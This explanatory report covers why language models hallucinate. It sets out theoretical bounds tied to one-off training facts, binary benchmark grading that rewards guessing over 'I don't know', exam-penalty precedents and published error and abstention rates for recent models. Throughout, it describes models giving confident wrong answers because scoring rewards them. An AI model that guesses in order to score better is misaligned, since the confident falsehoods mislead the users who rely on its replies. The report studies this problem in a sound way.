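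The proof treats replies above and below the cutoff separately. Each error above the cutoff is misclassified and makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test. The model produces it with a probability of more than 1/|E|, so it adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the misclassification rate. Below the cutoff, the misclassified items are valid replies. In the example they make up 20% of the text, and because δ is zero, the model also gives 20% of its probability to replies below the cutoff. Each valid reply there has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so their total probability is at most |V|/|E|, and errors make up the rest of the 20%.

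Pretraining tends to make δ small because it penalizes the model for giving low probability to text that occurs in the training data. If the replies above the cutoff make up 80% of that text but get only 70% of the model's probability, raising the probabilities of all those replies by the same factor would reduce the penalty.

The model in the example could also abstain on the 20 unknown birthdays, which would give it an error rate of zero, or name one wrong date for each with full confidence, which would give it an error rate of 20%. In both cases, the model puts all of its probability on replies above the cutoff, but those replies make up only 80% of the text, so δ is 20% and the bound drops to about zero. Avoiding all hallucination on such questions therefore requires giving up calibration in this sense, but giving it up doesn't guarantee fewer hallucinations.

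### Why 20% one-offs mean about 20% errors

For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues replace the misclassification rate with the singleton rate, which is easier to count. It is the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, divided by the number of training examples. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, Kalai and colleagues expect a pretrained model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts.

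That figure is an approximation for very large collections. The full bound subtracts δ, 2/|E| and (35 + 6 ln N)/√N from the singleton rate, where N is the number of training examples. With 364 wrong dates, 2/|E| is about half a percentage point. The last term is 11.8 points for a million examples, so even when δ is zero, a singleton rate of 20% guarantees a minimum error rate of only about 7.7%. With 100 million examples, the last term falls to 1.5 points and the guaranteed minimum rises to about 18%.

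Birthdays that appear once in the data indicate how often questions will come up about people whose birthdays the data lack altogether. The theorem doesn't predict errors about the people whose birthdays appear once, because the model may have memorized those dates.

The singleton rate is also a share of mentions, not of people. Suppose the data contain 100 birthday mentions, of which 20 are of people mentioned only once and 80 are of eight celebrities mentioned ten times each. The singleton rate is 20%, although 20 of the 28 people are singletons. The predicted error rate likewise applies when questions about each person are as frequent as mentions of them in the training text, so users who ask mostly about obscure people can expect more errors.

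Adding "I don't know" to the training text doesn't remove the problem, and the theorem allows for training text with many such answers. A writer's "I don't know" reflects what the writer knew, so a model that imitates such text learns how often people abstain on a question. That frequency may have little to do with whether the model has learned the answer.

The general bound also covers some errors that have causes other than missing facts. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a trigram model, which chooses each word from the two before it. It has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with "his mind". Both end in "out of", so the model can't tell them apart and gets at least half of its completions wrong. Avoiding these errors takes a better model rather than more data.

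### A test on small models

The theorems are proved, but real training might violate their assumptions badly enough to make them useless as predictions. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested this by controlling how often facts repeated in the training data. They first trained bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it, on 10,000 film records listing actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. As the monofact rate rose from 0 to 100%, hallucination rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50%. Miscalibration also rose, and because the bound subtracts miscalibration from the monofact rate, hallucination can stay below that rate.

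They then fine-tuned four small language models, two versions each of T5 and GPT-2, on synthetic biographies with monofact rates between 15.5% and 99.8%. (Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples.) Again, lower monofact rates led to fewer hallucinations.

Miao and Kearns also made models miscalibrated on purpose, to see if hallucination would fall while the monofact rate stayed the same. Late in the training of the smallest T5 model, they repeated 5% of the biographies ten times. Hallucination fell by about 40%, and accuracy on direct questions barely changed. They attribute this to the model giving more of its probability to statements it had learned well and less to uncertain ones. In the GPT-2 models, however, late repetition increased hallucination, and only early repetition reduced it, by 8–10%. Miscalibration makes a lower hallucination rate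 possible, but its effect depends on the model and on when it is introduced.

These results support the direction of the theorem's prediction more than its exact size. Miao and Kearns found that the numerical relationship varied considerably between models and datasets, so they didn't fit a formula. Their models are tiny by current standards. Kalai and Vempala reviewed the paper for the journal *PNAS*, and they were hardly neutral referees because it tests their own theorem. The experiments also had no "I don't know" option and no benchmark, so they are evidence only about the pretraining step.

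*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) concludes that simple counts in the training data can predict hallucination rates if the model is calibrated well enough. That condition is plausible for a model fresh from pretraining, but less so for a finished chatbot. On a multiple-choice exam, the pretrained version of OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated, and the version after reinforcement learning was noticeably worse. Kalai and Vempala see this as an expected side effect of reducing hallucination, though they note that the exam measures a different kind of calibration from the one in their theorem.

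### Why later training may leave the guesses in place

Post-training, the training that follows pretraining, could in principle eliminate hallucinations, as Santosh Vempala said in a talk in December 2025. Kalai and colleagues describe a trivial system that never hallucinates because it looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, passes sums to a calculator and replies "I don't know" to everything else. The pretraining theorems therefore can't explain why chatbots still guess, so the argument needs a second step.

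That step starts from binary grading, under which a model that guesses has an advantage over an equally knowledgeable model that abstains. Nearly all the popular benchmarks in the paper's survey give no credit for "I don't know". A hallucination test would favour the model that abstains, but a developer comparing models on dozens of benchmarks will still see the one that guesses ahead on most of them.

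The preprint contrasts guessing with the habit some chatbots had of opening their replies with "Certainly". A developer can fix that habit with one extra test, because dropping the word hardly affects any other score. Guessing is harder to fix, because abstaining instead lowers the score on every binary benchmark where some of the guesses would have been right. In an experiment reported in *Nature*, Kalai and colleagues had four frontier models answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. This reduced errors in all four models but also reduced accuracy (from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro), so a developer who judged the method by accuracy would reject it.

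The links in the argument have different kinds of support:

| Link | Kind of support |
|---|---|
| A calibrated pretrained model makes up arbitrary facts at about the singleton rate | Proved, for an idealized setting |
| Hallucination rises with the share of one-off facts | Measured, in small models |
| Guessing beats abstaining under binary grading | Proved |
| Most popular benchmarks give nothing for "I don't know" | Counted, in a survey of ten |
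| Reducing guesses can lower accuracy | Measured, for one method on four models |
| Developers choose models and data by benchmark scores | Documented for some models |
| These choices are a main reason why released models still guess | Inferred |

The 2025 preprint states the last step of the argument more strongly than OpenAI's article, dated a day later. The preprint's abstract says that models hallucinate "because the training and evaluation procedures reward guessing". The article calls accuracy scoreboards "one reason" and concedes that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". The weaker claim fits the evidence better, because the table doesn't show how large the effect is.

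### Is hallucination inevitable anyway?

Changing how models are graded would achieve little if every possible model had to hallucinate. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* that hallucination is mathematically inevitable. They list all computable models and all questions, then define the correct answer to the first question to differ from the first model's answer, the correct answer to the second question to differ from the second model's answer, and so on. Every model on the list is therefore wrong on at least one question. They make a similar argument from the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program will ever stop, which no program can solve in every case.

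Both arguments depend on what counts as a hallucination. The first counts any reply other than the specified answer as a failure, even "I don't know". The second requires the model to answer yes or no. OpenAI's article says hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. The two arguments show that no model can answer everything correctly, which Kalai and colleagues accept. They don't show how often a model will fail, and it could fail on infinitely many questions that nobody ever asks.

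Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, discusses another impossibility result, a 2024 theorem by Bastounis and colleagues about systems that give consistent answers to differently worded versions of the same question. If such a system always answers, it must hallucinate infinitely often on some classes of problems, including one in basic arithmetic. To avoid this, it must in effect be able to work out when to say "I don't know". Ravikumar doesn't apply the theorem directly to current language models, which are not consistent in this sense.

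### The missing experiment

The persistence argument is causal, but its authors report no experiment that tests it as a whole. A suitable experiment would give two development teams the same pretrained model and have one choose its data, methods and final checkpoint by accuracy, and the other by a score that penalizes errors. If the first team's model guessed much more, that would directly support the argument. Without such an experiment, the support consists of the incentive to guess and developers' reports that they use benchmark scores to make such choices.

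Ravikumar makes the causal question easier to handle by separating three influences: the reward used in training, the choice of which model to release, and decisions about the product people use. A benchmark shapes the choice of which model to release, but it affects the training reward only if developers also train on it. Evidence about training rewards therefore can't settle whether leaderboards affect which models are released.

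Even at the training stage, the cause can be hard to isolate. Ravikumar cites experiments in which Yin and colleagues used reinforcement learning to improve models' reasoning, then gave them tasks for which no suitable tool was available. The trained models made up tool calls more often, even when they had been trained only on school mathematics problems. This fits the idea that rewarding only correct answers teaches a model to always produce something. But the same problem appeared when a prompt switched a model into reasoning mode without any new training, so reasoning itself may contribute, whatever the reward.

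Recent progress also counts against a strong version of the argument. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained far more often than the older o4-mini and was slightly less accurate, but OpenAI released it anyway. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since the early models, and Ravikumar says post-training for honesty has narrowed the gap. The argument can still hold if accuracy scores slow this progress without stopping it, but this is much harder to check, because it depends on how fast hallucination rates would have fallen if models had been scored differently.

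### Rival causes

Even without benchmarks, human raters may reward confidence. If they prefer a confident wrong answer to an honest "I'm not sure", perhaps because they don't check the answer, training on their preferences makes confident wrong answers more likely. Changing leaderboards would not remove this pressure. A supporter of the grading argument could reply that the raters are also applying a bad scoring rule. The general point about incentives would still hold, but the remedy would be to change what raters reward as well as the benchmarks.

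Fine-tuning on facts that are new to the model is another possible cause. Miao and Kearns cite 2024 work by Kang and colleagues in which unfamiliar fine-tuning examples increased hallucination. Kalai and colleagues cite 2024 work by Gekhman and colleagues, which found that fine-tuning on new information can reduce hallucination at first and increase it later. These examples may train the model to give specific answers it doesn't know, so that it learns to answer without knowledge. This could happen even if developers ignored leaderboards. But leaderboards could make it worse if developers prefer fine-tuning data that always contain an answer because such data raise accuracy.

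*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) suggests a more mechanical cause of guessing. It traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku handles questions about people. The model declines to answer by default, but internal features that respond to familiar names switch off that default. The model can therefore make up an answer when it recognises a name but knows little about the person. This learned default conflicts with the preprint's claim that models are "always in 'test-taking' mode". The mechanism is still compatible with the grading argument, because binary rewards could be one reason why a familiar name is enough to switch off the refusal.

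These causes can operate together. Mohsin and colleagues list evaluation as one of four sources of hallucination, along with theoretical limits, flawed data and a trade-off between creativity and accuracy. Nobody has shown what share of the remaining guesses each cause explains.

### Would users accept the remedy?

Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield objected in *The Conversation* in 2025 that people may abandon a chatbot that often says "I don't know". If so, a company has a commercial reason to keep its model guessing even if every leaderboard penalizes errors. The objection is to the proposed remedy, but it also suggests another explanation for guessing besides grading, since developers may have been responding to users all along.

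OpenAI's published rules for its models rank a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. These rules state what the company wants and aren't evidence of what users prefer. Abstention rates on SimpleQA probably exaggerate the problem, because its questions are much harder than most everyday ones. Still, Ravikumar calls benchmark reform "necessary, not sufficient", partly because it doesn't govern product decisions. Better abstention can also cost money, since the consistency check that Kalai and colleagues tried takes three model calls instead of one, two to answer the question and a third to compare the answers.

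No single threshold suits every user. Kalai and colleagues note that a made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a wrong capacity limit for an elevator. An open rubric would let one model handle both cases, but they concede that real users rarely state a threshold. A model could do well on tests that state a threshold and still misjudge the stakes of an ordinary question. They suggest that benchmarks could also include questions without a stated rule and score the replies by how much harm an error would do in that situation. This would test the judgement users need, but the benchmark's designers would first have to agree on how harmful each error is.

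## What penalties for wrong answers did in human exams

Exam boards used penalties for wrong answers long before anyone proposed them for language models, and Kalai and colleagues cite several American and Indian exams as precedents. For most of these exams, the boards set the penalty just high enough to cancel the points that students gain by luck on multiple-choice questions, which is a narrower aim than reducing false statements.

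### Why a quarter of a point

On a question with five options, a student who picks at random is right one time in five. If each wrong answer loses a quarter of a point, four wrong answers cancel one right one, so a blind guess is worth zero on average. With k options, the penalty that makes a blind guess worth zero is 1/(k − 1), or a third of a point when there are four. Test designers call this formula scoring, and they call a plain count of correct answers number-right or rights-only scoring.

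By the threshold formula, with a quarter-point penalty, answering is worthwhile when the chance of being right is above 20%. A student who can rule out one of the five options and picks at random from the rest gains 1/16 of a point on average. Ruling out two options raises the gain to 1/6, and ruling out three raises it to 3/8. Math with Bad Drawings' *The Lesson I Learned from Hating on the SAT's Guessing Policy* (2014) objects to the popular name "guessing penalty" because the scorer sees only whether an answer is right or wrong and can't tell a guess from a deduction.

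The SAT, an American university admissions test, used the quarter-point penalty until 2016. Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which test university-level courses taught in schools, deducted a quarter of a point for a wrong answer on questions with five options and a third of a point on questions with four, according to College Explorations (2010), an admissions blog. The GRE Subject Tests for graduate school applicants used to deduct a quarter of a point, but ETS's *Strategies & Tips* now advises candidates to answer every question because wrong answers don't lose points.

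Other exams still discourage guessing. The AMC 12, an American mathematics contest for schools, gives credit for blanks, according to the AoPS Wiki. India's entrance exams for medicine (NEET) and engineering (JEE) deduct marks for wrong answers, as does GATE, an Indian exam for engineering and science graduates. NDTV's *NEET UG 2026 Re-Exam* gives the marking rules for NEET, and IIT Kanpur's *Question Paper Pattern* gives those for GATE.

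| Exam | Options | Right | Blank | Wrong | Threshold | Average gain from a blind guess over a blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT, until 2016 | 5 | 1 | 0 | −1/4 | 20% | 0 |
| AMC 12 | 5 | 6 | 1.5 | 0 | 25% | −0.3 |
| NEET, 2026 | 4 | 4 | 0 | −1 | 20% | +0.25 |
| GATE, 2026 (one-mark questions) | 4 | 1 | 0 | −1/3 | 25% | 0 |

NEET's penalty is too small to offset the expected gain from random guessing. A candidate who marked all 180 questions at random could expect 45 of the 720 marks. The AMC 12 is stricter, since a student who rules out one option only breaks even by guessing. From 2002 to 2006 a blank earned 2.5 points, so a student needed a 42% chance of being right to break even. Even a student who had narrowed the choice to three options did better, on average, to leave the question blank.

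GATE does not penalize wrong answers on questions where candidates type in a number, presumably because a blind guess is almost never right. SimpleQA's questions also have no answer choices, so the rationale for formula scoring gives little reason to penalize wrong answers there. The reason to penalize models is that a false answer can mislead the person who asked, whereas an examiner already knows the answer.

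### Why the College Board dropped its penalties

The College Board, which runs the SAT and the AP exams, stopped deducting points for wrong answers on the AP exams in May 2011. Its explanation, reproduced in Diamond Bar High School's *Changes In Advanced Placement Exams Announced*, was that it needed more versions of each exam as AP spread around the world, and counting correct answers made it easier to keep them equally difficult. It added that research had found both scoring methods valid.

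In March 2014, the College Board (2014) announced that the SAT would also stop deducting points for wrong answers in spring 2016. It described this rights-only scoring as "simpler, more transparent". Education Week (2014) reported that the change was also meant to discourage "extraneous test-taking strategies", and that the new test would have four options per question instead of five. Together, the changes raised the expected score from a blind guess from zero to a quarter of a point.

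Neither announcement says that penalties had failed to reduce guessing or were unfair to cautious students, so the College Board's decision is weak evidence against penalties for students or models.

### Blanks that lost points

*To Guess or Not to Guess* (Budescu and Bar-Hillel, 1993) shows that under formula scoring, answering a question never gives a student a lower expected score than leaving it blank. Yet exam instructions often told students not to guess. The psychometrician Frederick Davis complained in 1967 that students who ignored this instruction were likely to score higher than equally able students who obeyed it, according to *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests* (2025), a teaching module from the National Council on Measurement in Education.

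In *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess*, Baldiga (2012) measured how many points people lose by skipping questions. In a laboratory experiment, 406 people answered 20 history questions from SAT practice tests and earned money for their points. Some lost a quarter of a point for each wrong answer, and others lost nothing. Because Baldiga had cut the options from five to four, even a blind guess gained 1/16 of a point on average under the penalty, so everyone should have answered every question. Participants then answered the same questions again, this time without being allowed to skip, and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. The payment rule rewarded them for stating their true beliefs.

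All but one person answered every question when there was no penalty. When wrong answers were penalized, men skipped an average of 1.57 questions and women 2.84. The gap persisted when Baldiga compared men and women with the same knowledge and confidence in their answers. Each skipped question lowered a participant's score by nearly a quarter of a point. This is roughly the expected loss if people had a 40% chance, twice the threshold, of being right on the questions they skipped. Women scored nearly half a point less out of 20 than men who knew as much.

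Baldiga also offered each participant 20 gambles with the same stakes as the questions but with known odds. People who turned down more of the risky gambles also skipped more questions. Still, the 2014 journal version of *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess* reports that attitudes to risk explain less than half of the difference between men and women.

The payments in the laboratory were small, but test-takers leave similar blanks when much more is at stake. Baldiga cites a 2012 analysis by Tannenbaum of the SAT mathematics test from autumn 2001, in which women skipped more questions than men. Tannenbaum estimated that this could explain up to 40% of the gender gap in scores. In *The impact of penalties for wrong answers on the gender gap in test scores*, Coffman and Klinowski (2020) found that when Chile removed the penalty from its national university entrance exam, the gender gap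 in skipped questions shrank by 70% and the gap in scores narrowed, mainly among the strongest students. (Coffman published the laboratory experiment under the name Baldiga.) In another natural experiment, Hartford and Spearman (2022) also found that penalties hurt high-scoring women most. One possible reason is that strong students' uncertain answers are right more often, so they lose more points by skipping a question.

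Credit for blanks can have the same effect as a penalty for wrong answers. In *Brave Boys and Play-it-Safe Girls*, Iriberri and Rey-Biel analysed about 10,000 mathematics tests in which a blank earned one point on half the questions and nothing on the other half. Wrong answers always scored zero. Where blanks earned a point, girls left more questions blank than boys did, and this lowered their final scores.

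Caution does not lower scores in every study. For *Gender Differences in Academic Performance*, Funk and Perrone gave more than 500 economics students at a Spanish university a final exam with penalties on only some of the questions, and varied at random which ones. Women did better than men on both parts, and their lead was larger on the part with penalties. Risk-averse students answered differently from risk-takers, but their overall scores were no worse. Both kinds of result are possible because the effect of caution depends on which questions students skip. Leaving a question blank does not lower a student's expected score when their chance of being right is exactly at the threshold, and lowers it very little when their chance is just above.

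### Less luck, more caution

The case for penalties is that guessing adds luck to scores. Suppose two students have no idea about the same 20 five-option questions. If both guess under rights-only scoring, each can expect 4 points with a standard deviation of 1.8, so one may well beat the other by two or three points through luck. If both leave the questions blank, the luck disappears. But if both guess despite a quarter-point penalty, the standard deviation rises to 2.2. The penalty therefore reduces luck only by deterring guesses, and some students are more easily deterred than others.

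Specialists have disagreed for decades about whether the exchange is worthwhile. Lord (1974), in *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*, rejected the usual assumption that students either know an answer or guess at random, and argued that formula scoring is clearly superior under a more plausible assumption. Bar-Hillel, Budescu and Attali (2004), in *Scoring and Keying Multiple Choice Tests*, call formula scoring "irrational" and prefer simply counting correct answers. In the simulations in *Efficient Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests*, the two rules estimated ability with similar accuracy, and a test using either would need about 30% more questions to match a rule that gave blanks the optimal mark.

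Supporters also cite evidence, summarized in *Elimination testing with adapted scoring reduces guessing and anxiety in multiple-choice assessments*, that penalties make tests more reliable, meaning that students' scores are more consistent from one set of questions to another. But consistency alone doesn't show that a score measures knowledge, because scores are also consistent when a student is always too cautious and loses points on every test.

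### Asking students how sure they are

Confidence-based marking replaces the choice between answering and skipping with a choice of how much to stake. Tony Gardner-Medwin, a physiologist, introduced it at University College London in 1994. Students attach a confidence level of 1, 2 or 3 to each answer. A right answer earns that number of marks, and a wrong one loses 0, 2 or 6. The average marks are:

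| Chance of being right | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 0 | −1.5 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 1.6 | 2.1 |

Level 2 is the best choice when the chance of being right is between 67% and 80%, and level 3 is best above 80%. A wrong answer at level 1 loses no marks, so students never gain by leaving a blank. Lucky guesses also count for less, because students who know they are guessing will usually choose level 1. However, caution can still lower a student's score. A student who is 85% sure but chooses level 1 expects 0.85 marks, compared with 1.65 at level 3.

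*Analysis of exams using certainty-based marking* (Gardner-Medwin, 2006) describes 17 medical exams that used the scheme, each with more than 300 students and 250 to 300 true-or-false questions. *Confidence Based Marking*, written by advocates of the scheme, reports that it gave more reliable and more valid scores than counting correct answers. Reliability could have improved partly because students have stable habits of confidence, so the evidence on validity matters more. *Confidence Based Marking* also reports that students readily accept the scheme but few teachers use it. In an Australian pilot with 400 medical students, however, only 8% to 15% used the optional weekly quizzes, and students liked the method but preferred not to have it in exams.

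### From students to models

A given penalty for wrong answers sets the same confidence threshold for answering whether the test-taker is a model or a student, and a model can also lose points by abstaining too readily. In a school exam, it is a flaw if scores depend on caution, since a university wants to know what applicants have learned. But deciding when to answer is part of a chatbot's task, so a benchmark may reasonably measure it.

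The main difference between models and students is that developers can retrain a model. They can score it on thousands of questions and adjust it until it abstains at about the intended threshold, and researchers can also reward it for stating its confidence accurately. An exam board can do little to change students' attitudes to risk, though willingness to guess may vary with the test and the subject. When Baldiga told participants that the questions came from SAT practice tests and converted their points to an SAT-style scale, they skipped 1.62 questions on average instead of 2.87, with the same penalty and the same pay. One explanation Baldiga offers is that participants remembered the SAT's advice to guess after ruling out an option. *Gender differences in leaving questions blank on high-stakes standardized tests*, a study of Turkey's university entrance exam by Saygin and Atwater, found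 that women skipped more questions than men in the quantitative track but not in the others. Within that track, the gap was larger in mathematics and reversed in literature. A general dislike of risk would not produce that reversal. If habits from other tests and subjects affect how people respond to a penalty, earlier training under binary grading might also affect how a model responds to one.

The exams also provide little evidence about penalties as large as those proposed for models. Their thresholds ranged from 20% to 42%, while Kalai and colleagues suggest values such as 75% and 90%. Confidence-based marking comes closer, since moving from level 2 to level 3 gains one mark if the answer is right and loses four if it is wrong, which is equivalent to L = 4 and a threshold of 80%. But students who doubt an answer can still submit it at a lower level, so the scheme doesn't show how many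 good answers people would withhold if a blank were the only alternative.

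## What published tests reward, and how released models score

To support their claim about grading, Kalai and colleagues surveyed ten benchmarks behind well-known leaderboards, the public tables that rank models by score, and found that nine use binary grading. A few other tests count errors and abstentions separately. On those tests, the leading models differ greatly in how often they give a wrong answer instead of abstaining.

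### Ten benchmarks from four leaderboards

For their June 2025 survey, Kalai and colleagues took every benchmark on two curated leaderboards. HELM Capabilities, the main table of a large evaluation project, had five. The Open LLM Leaderboard, a popular ranking of open models, had six, including three that were also on HELM Capabilities. They added two benchmarks that have their own leaderboards: SWE-bench, which tests programming, and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which has 2,500 very hard questions from dozens of fields.

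| Benchmark | Leaderboard | What earns credit | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | HELM and Open LLM | Right option | None |
| MMLU-Pro | HELM and Open LLM | Right option | None |
| IFEval | HELM and Open LLM | Following instructions that a program can check | None |
| Omni-MATH | HELM | Answer equivalent to the reference | None |
| WildBench | HELM | Rating by a language model, up to 10 | Partial |
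| BBH | Open LLM | Right option or exact match | None |
| MATH, hardest level | Open LLM | Answer equivalent to the reference | None |
| MuSR | Open LLM | Right option | None |
| SWE-bench | Its own | Code change that passes the tests | None |
| HLE | Its own | Right option or equivalent answer | None |

HELM's maintainers say they considered how recent, clear and widely used a benchmark was, and whether top models had already mastered it. They don't list its treatment of uncertainty as a factor.

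Ten prominent benchmarks are not a representative sample of the hundreds that exist, but prominence matters more for an argument about incentives, because a score affects a model only if its developers care about it. Google's announcement of Gemini 2.5 Pro included results for GPQA, SWE-bench and HLE, and Stanford's 2025 AI Index covered six of the ten. The AI Index also said that hallucination benchmarks "have struggled to gain traction within the AI community".

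Language models grade four of the ten benchmarks, and they sometimes accept long, wrong answers. A model tested on one of these four can therefore earn a point by bluffing, even if it has no chance of being right.

WildBench, the one exception to binary grading, may discourage abstention even more. It uses real conversations with users, and a language model rates each reply. The rubric gives 3 or 4 points to a reply that doesn't meaningfully help the user, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as "factual errors, hallucinations". Kalai and colleagues reason that "I don't know" could score in the lower band. If so, a made-up answer would score about two points more than an abstention, whereas binary grading scores them equally. This is an inference from the rubric's wording, not from measured scores for abstentions.

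### Changes since the survey

Kalai and colleagues wanted mainstream benchmarks to add a stated penalty for wrong answers. Changes since then have been more modest, and the clearest examples come from one firm, Artificial Analysis. Its Intelligence Index combines nine tests into one score. In the version that Artificial Analysis (2026) launched in October, accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% and avoiding hallucinations on the same test counts for 5%. HLE remains in the index as HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions that also counts for 10%.

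Artificial Analysis says another of its composites, the Decision Index, includes the multiple-choice questions from HLE "with an option to decline". The option alone doesn't remove the reward for guessing if declining scores no higher than a wrong answer.

In Harvey LAB-AA v1.1, a legal benchmark that Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists among the firm's other tests, AI agents prepare legal documents and graders check them against the source files. A document that contains a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every criterion. An agent that adds a doubtful detail therefore risks losing the points that the rest of its work has earned. But an agent that hands in nothing also gets no credit, so it has no reason to decline a task altogether.

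### SimpleQA: errors and blanks in separate columns

SimpleQA grades each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted, so readers can apply any penalty for wrong answers afterwards. Wei and colleagues had trainers write questions with a single answer that would not change over time, then kept only those to which a second trainer gave the same answer. The first trainer also looked at four replies from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and could keep a question only if at least one reply was wrong, which is why SimpleQA's questions are much harder than everyday ones.

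The answer key has errors too. Wei and colleagues had a third trainer answer 1,000 of the questions and estimated from the disagreements that about 3% of the benchmark is faulty. For example, reputable websites give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve. The automatic grader seems to be a smaller problem, since the researchers disagreed with two of the 300 decisions they read.

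Wei and colleagues recommended a fixed penalty, but their results table reports the F-score. The last two columns below are calculated from their results. One subtracts a point for each error (L = 1), and the other divides errors by all questions not answered correctly, as AA-Omniscience does. All figures except the F-score are percentages or points per 100 questions.

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted | F-score | Correct minus incorrect | Errors among questions not answered correctly |
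|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7 | 48.1 | 9.2 | 44.8 | −5.4 | 84% |
| GPT-4o | 38.2 | 60.8 | 1.0 | 38.4 | −22.6 | 98% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9 | 36.1 | 35.0 | 35.0 | −7.2 | 51% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1 | 19.6 | 75.3 | 8.2 | −14.5 | 21% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.6 | 90.5 | 0.9 | 8.6 | −81.9 | 99% |

GPT-4o scores nine points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on accuracy and three points higher on the F-score. It falls behind Sonnet when the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds 0.38, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 27%. At a penalty of 1, it also scores below Claude 3 Haiku, which answered only one question in twenty correctly but left three quarters unanswered. Every model in the table has a negative total at that penalty, so a program that always replied "I don't know" would rank first with a score of zero.

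*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) cleaned up the benchmark by removing duplicates, correcting answers and balancing the topics, leaving 1,000 questions. It kept the F-score as its headline number and didn't adopt the penalty. Gemini 2.5 Pro led with 55.6, and at that score a guess helps whenever its chance of being right is above 28%.

### AA-Omniscience: a score and a rate

The first version of AA-Omniscience, by Jackson and colleagues, had 6,000 questions in six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. A language-model agent wrote the questions from academic and industry sources. The main score, which Artificial Analysis now calls the "Net Score", is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, and ranges from −100 to 100. Under this rule, answering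 raises a model's expected score only if the answer is more than 50% likely to be correct.

The second number is the hallucination rate, whose denominator includes partial answers as well as wrong answers and blanks. If A is accuracy and H the hallucination rate, both as fractions, errors make up H(1 − A) of all questions, and

net score = 100 × (A − H(1 − A))

When the benchmark came out in November 2025, only four of the 40 models tested scored above zero, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Gemini 3 Pro led with 13, mainly because of its accuracy. A model that answers only when its chance of being right is above 50% can expect a positive score, so a clearly negative score shows that a model answers too often for this rule. Such a model may answer as if the unstated penalty were smaller, overestimate its chance of being right, or both.

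### The figures for autumn 2026

Scores are much higher now than they were then, but hallucination rates among the top models still differ by a factor of more than ten. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a hallucination rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort, the setting that allows the most reasoning. Only Claude Fable 5.2 is more accurate than Astra. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

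All four figures come from version 1.1 of the test, released in October 2026, so they are comparable. For this version, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy or were already public, revised ambiguous or wrong ones, and added new ones.

The table converts the published figures for four models into replies per 100 questions and shows what each model would score under other penalties. The numbers of wrong answers and Opus 5.5's accuracy are calculated from rounded figures, so the totals for high penalties are approximate. GPT-6.2 Astra is missing because the calculation needs its exact accuracy.

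| Model | Right | Wrong | Blank or partial | Hallucination rate | L = 1 | L = 3 | L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79 | 12 | 9 | 57% | 67 | 43 | −29 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% | 48 | 13 | −91 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% | 54 | 44 | 16 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% | 46 | 42 | 29 |

Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy of any model on the test. Out of every 100 questions, it answers 79 correctly and about 12 incorrectly, and leaves about 9 unanswered. Argon answers 48 correctly and 2 incorrectly, and leaves 50 unanswered. Counting only the questions each model answers, Fable 5.2 is right about 87% of the time and Argon about 96%.

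The ranking depends on the penalty. At L = 1, Fable 5.2 is far ahead. At L = 3, Fable 5.2, Carbon and Argon are too close to rank from rounded figures, and at L = 9, Argon leads easily. These totals assume that the models would give the same replies under every rule, but a model told that an error would lose nine points might abstain more.

### A high rate is not always too much guessing

The hallucination rate depends on which answers were wrong, not on how sure the model was when it gave them, although Artificial Analysis describes the rate as the tendency to guess when a model doesn't know the answer.

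Suppose a model is certain of 61 answers in 100, has a 60% chance on each of 30 others and has no idea about the remaining nine. Under a penalty of 1, which sets the threshold at 50%, it should answer the first 91 and leave nine blank. It can expect 79 right answers and 12 wrong ones. These are Fable 5.2's totals, and they give a hallucination rate of 57%, even though no other choice of which questions to answer would raise the model's expected score. Fable 5.2's actual chances on each question may be quite different, so its published totals are compatible with either good judgement under that penalty or a good deal of reckless guessing.

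The rate can also rise when a model improves. A model with 60 right answers, 20 wrong ones and 20 blanks has a rate of 50%. If it learns the answers to ten questions it used to leave blank, the rate rises to 67%, although it makes no more errors. If it instead learns the answers to ten questions it used to get wrong, the rate falls to 33%. GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 50% on version 1.1, and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra has 59%. That increase alone doesn't show that the newer model gives more false answers.

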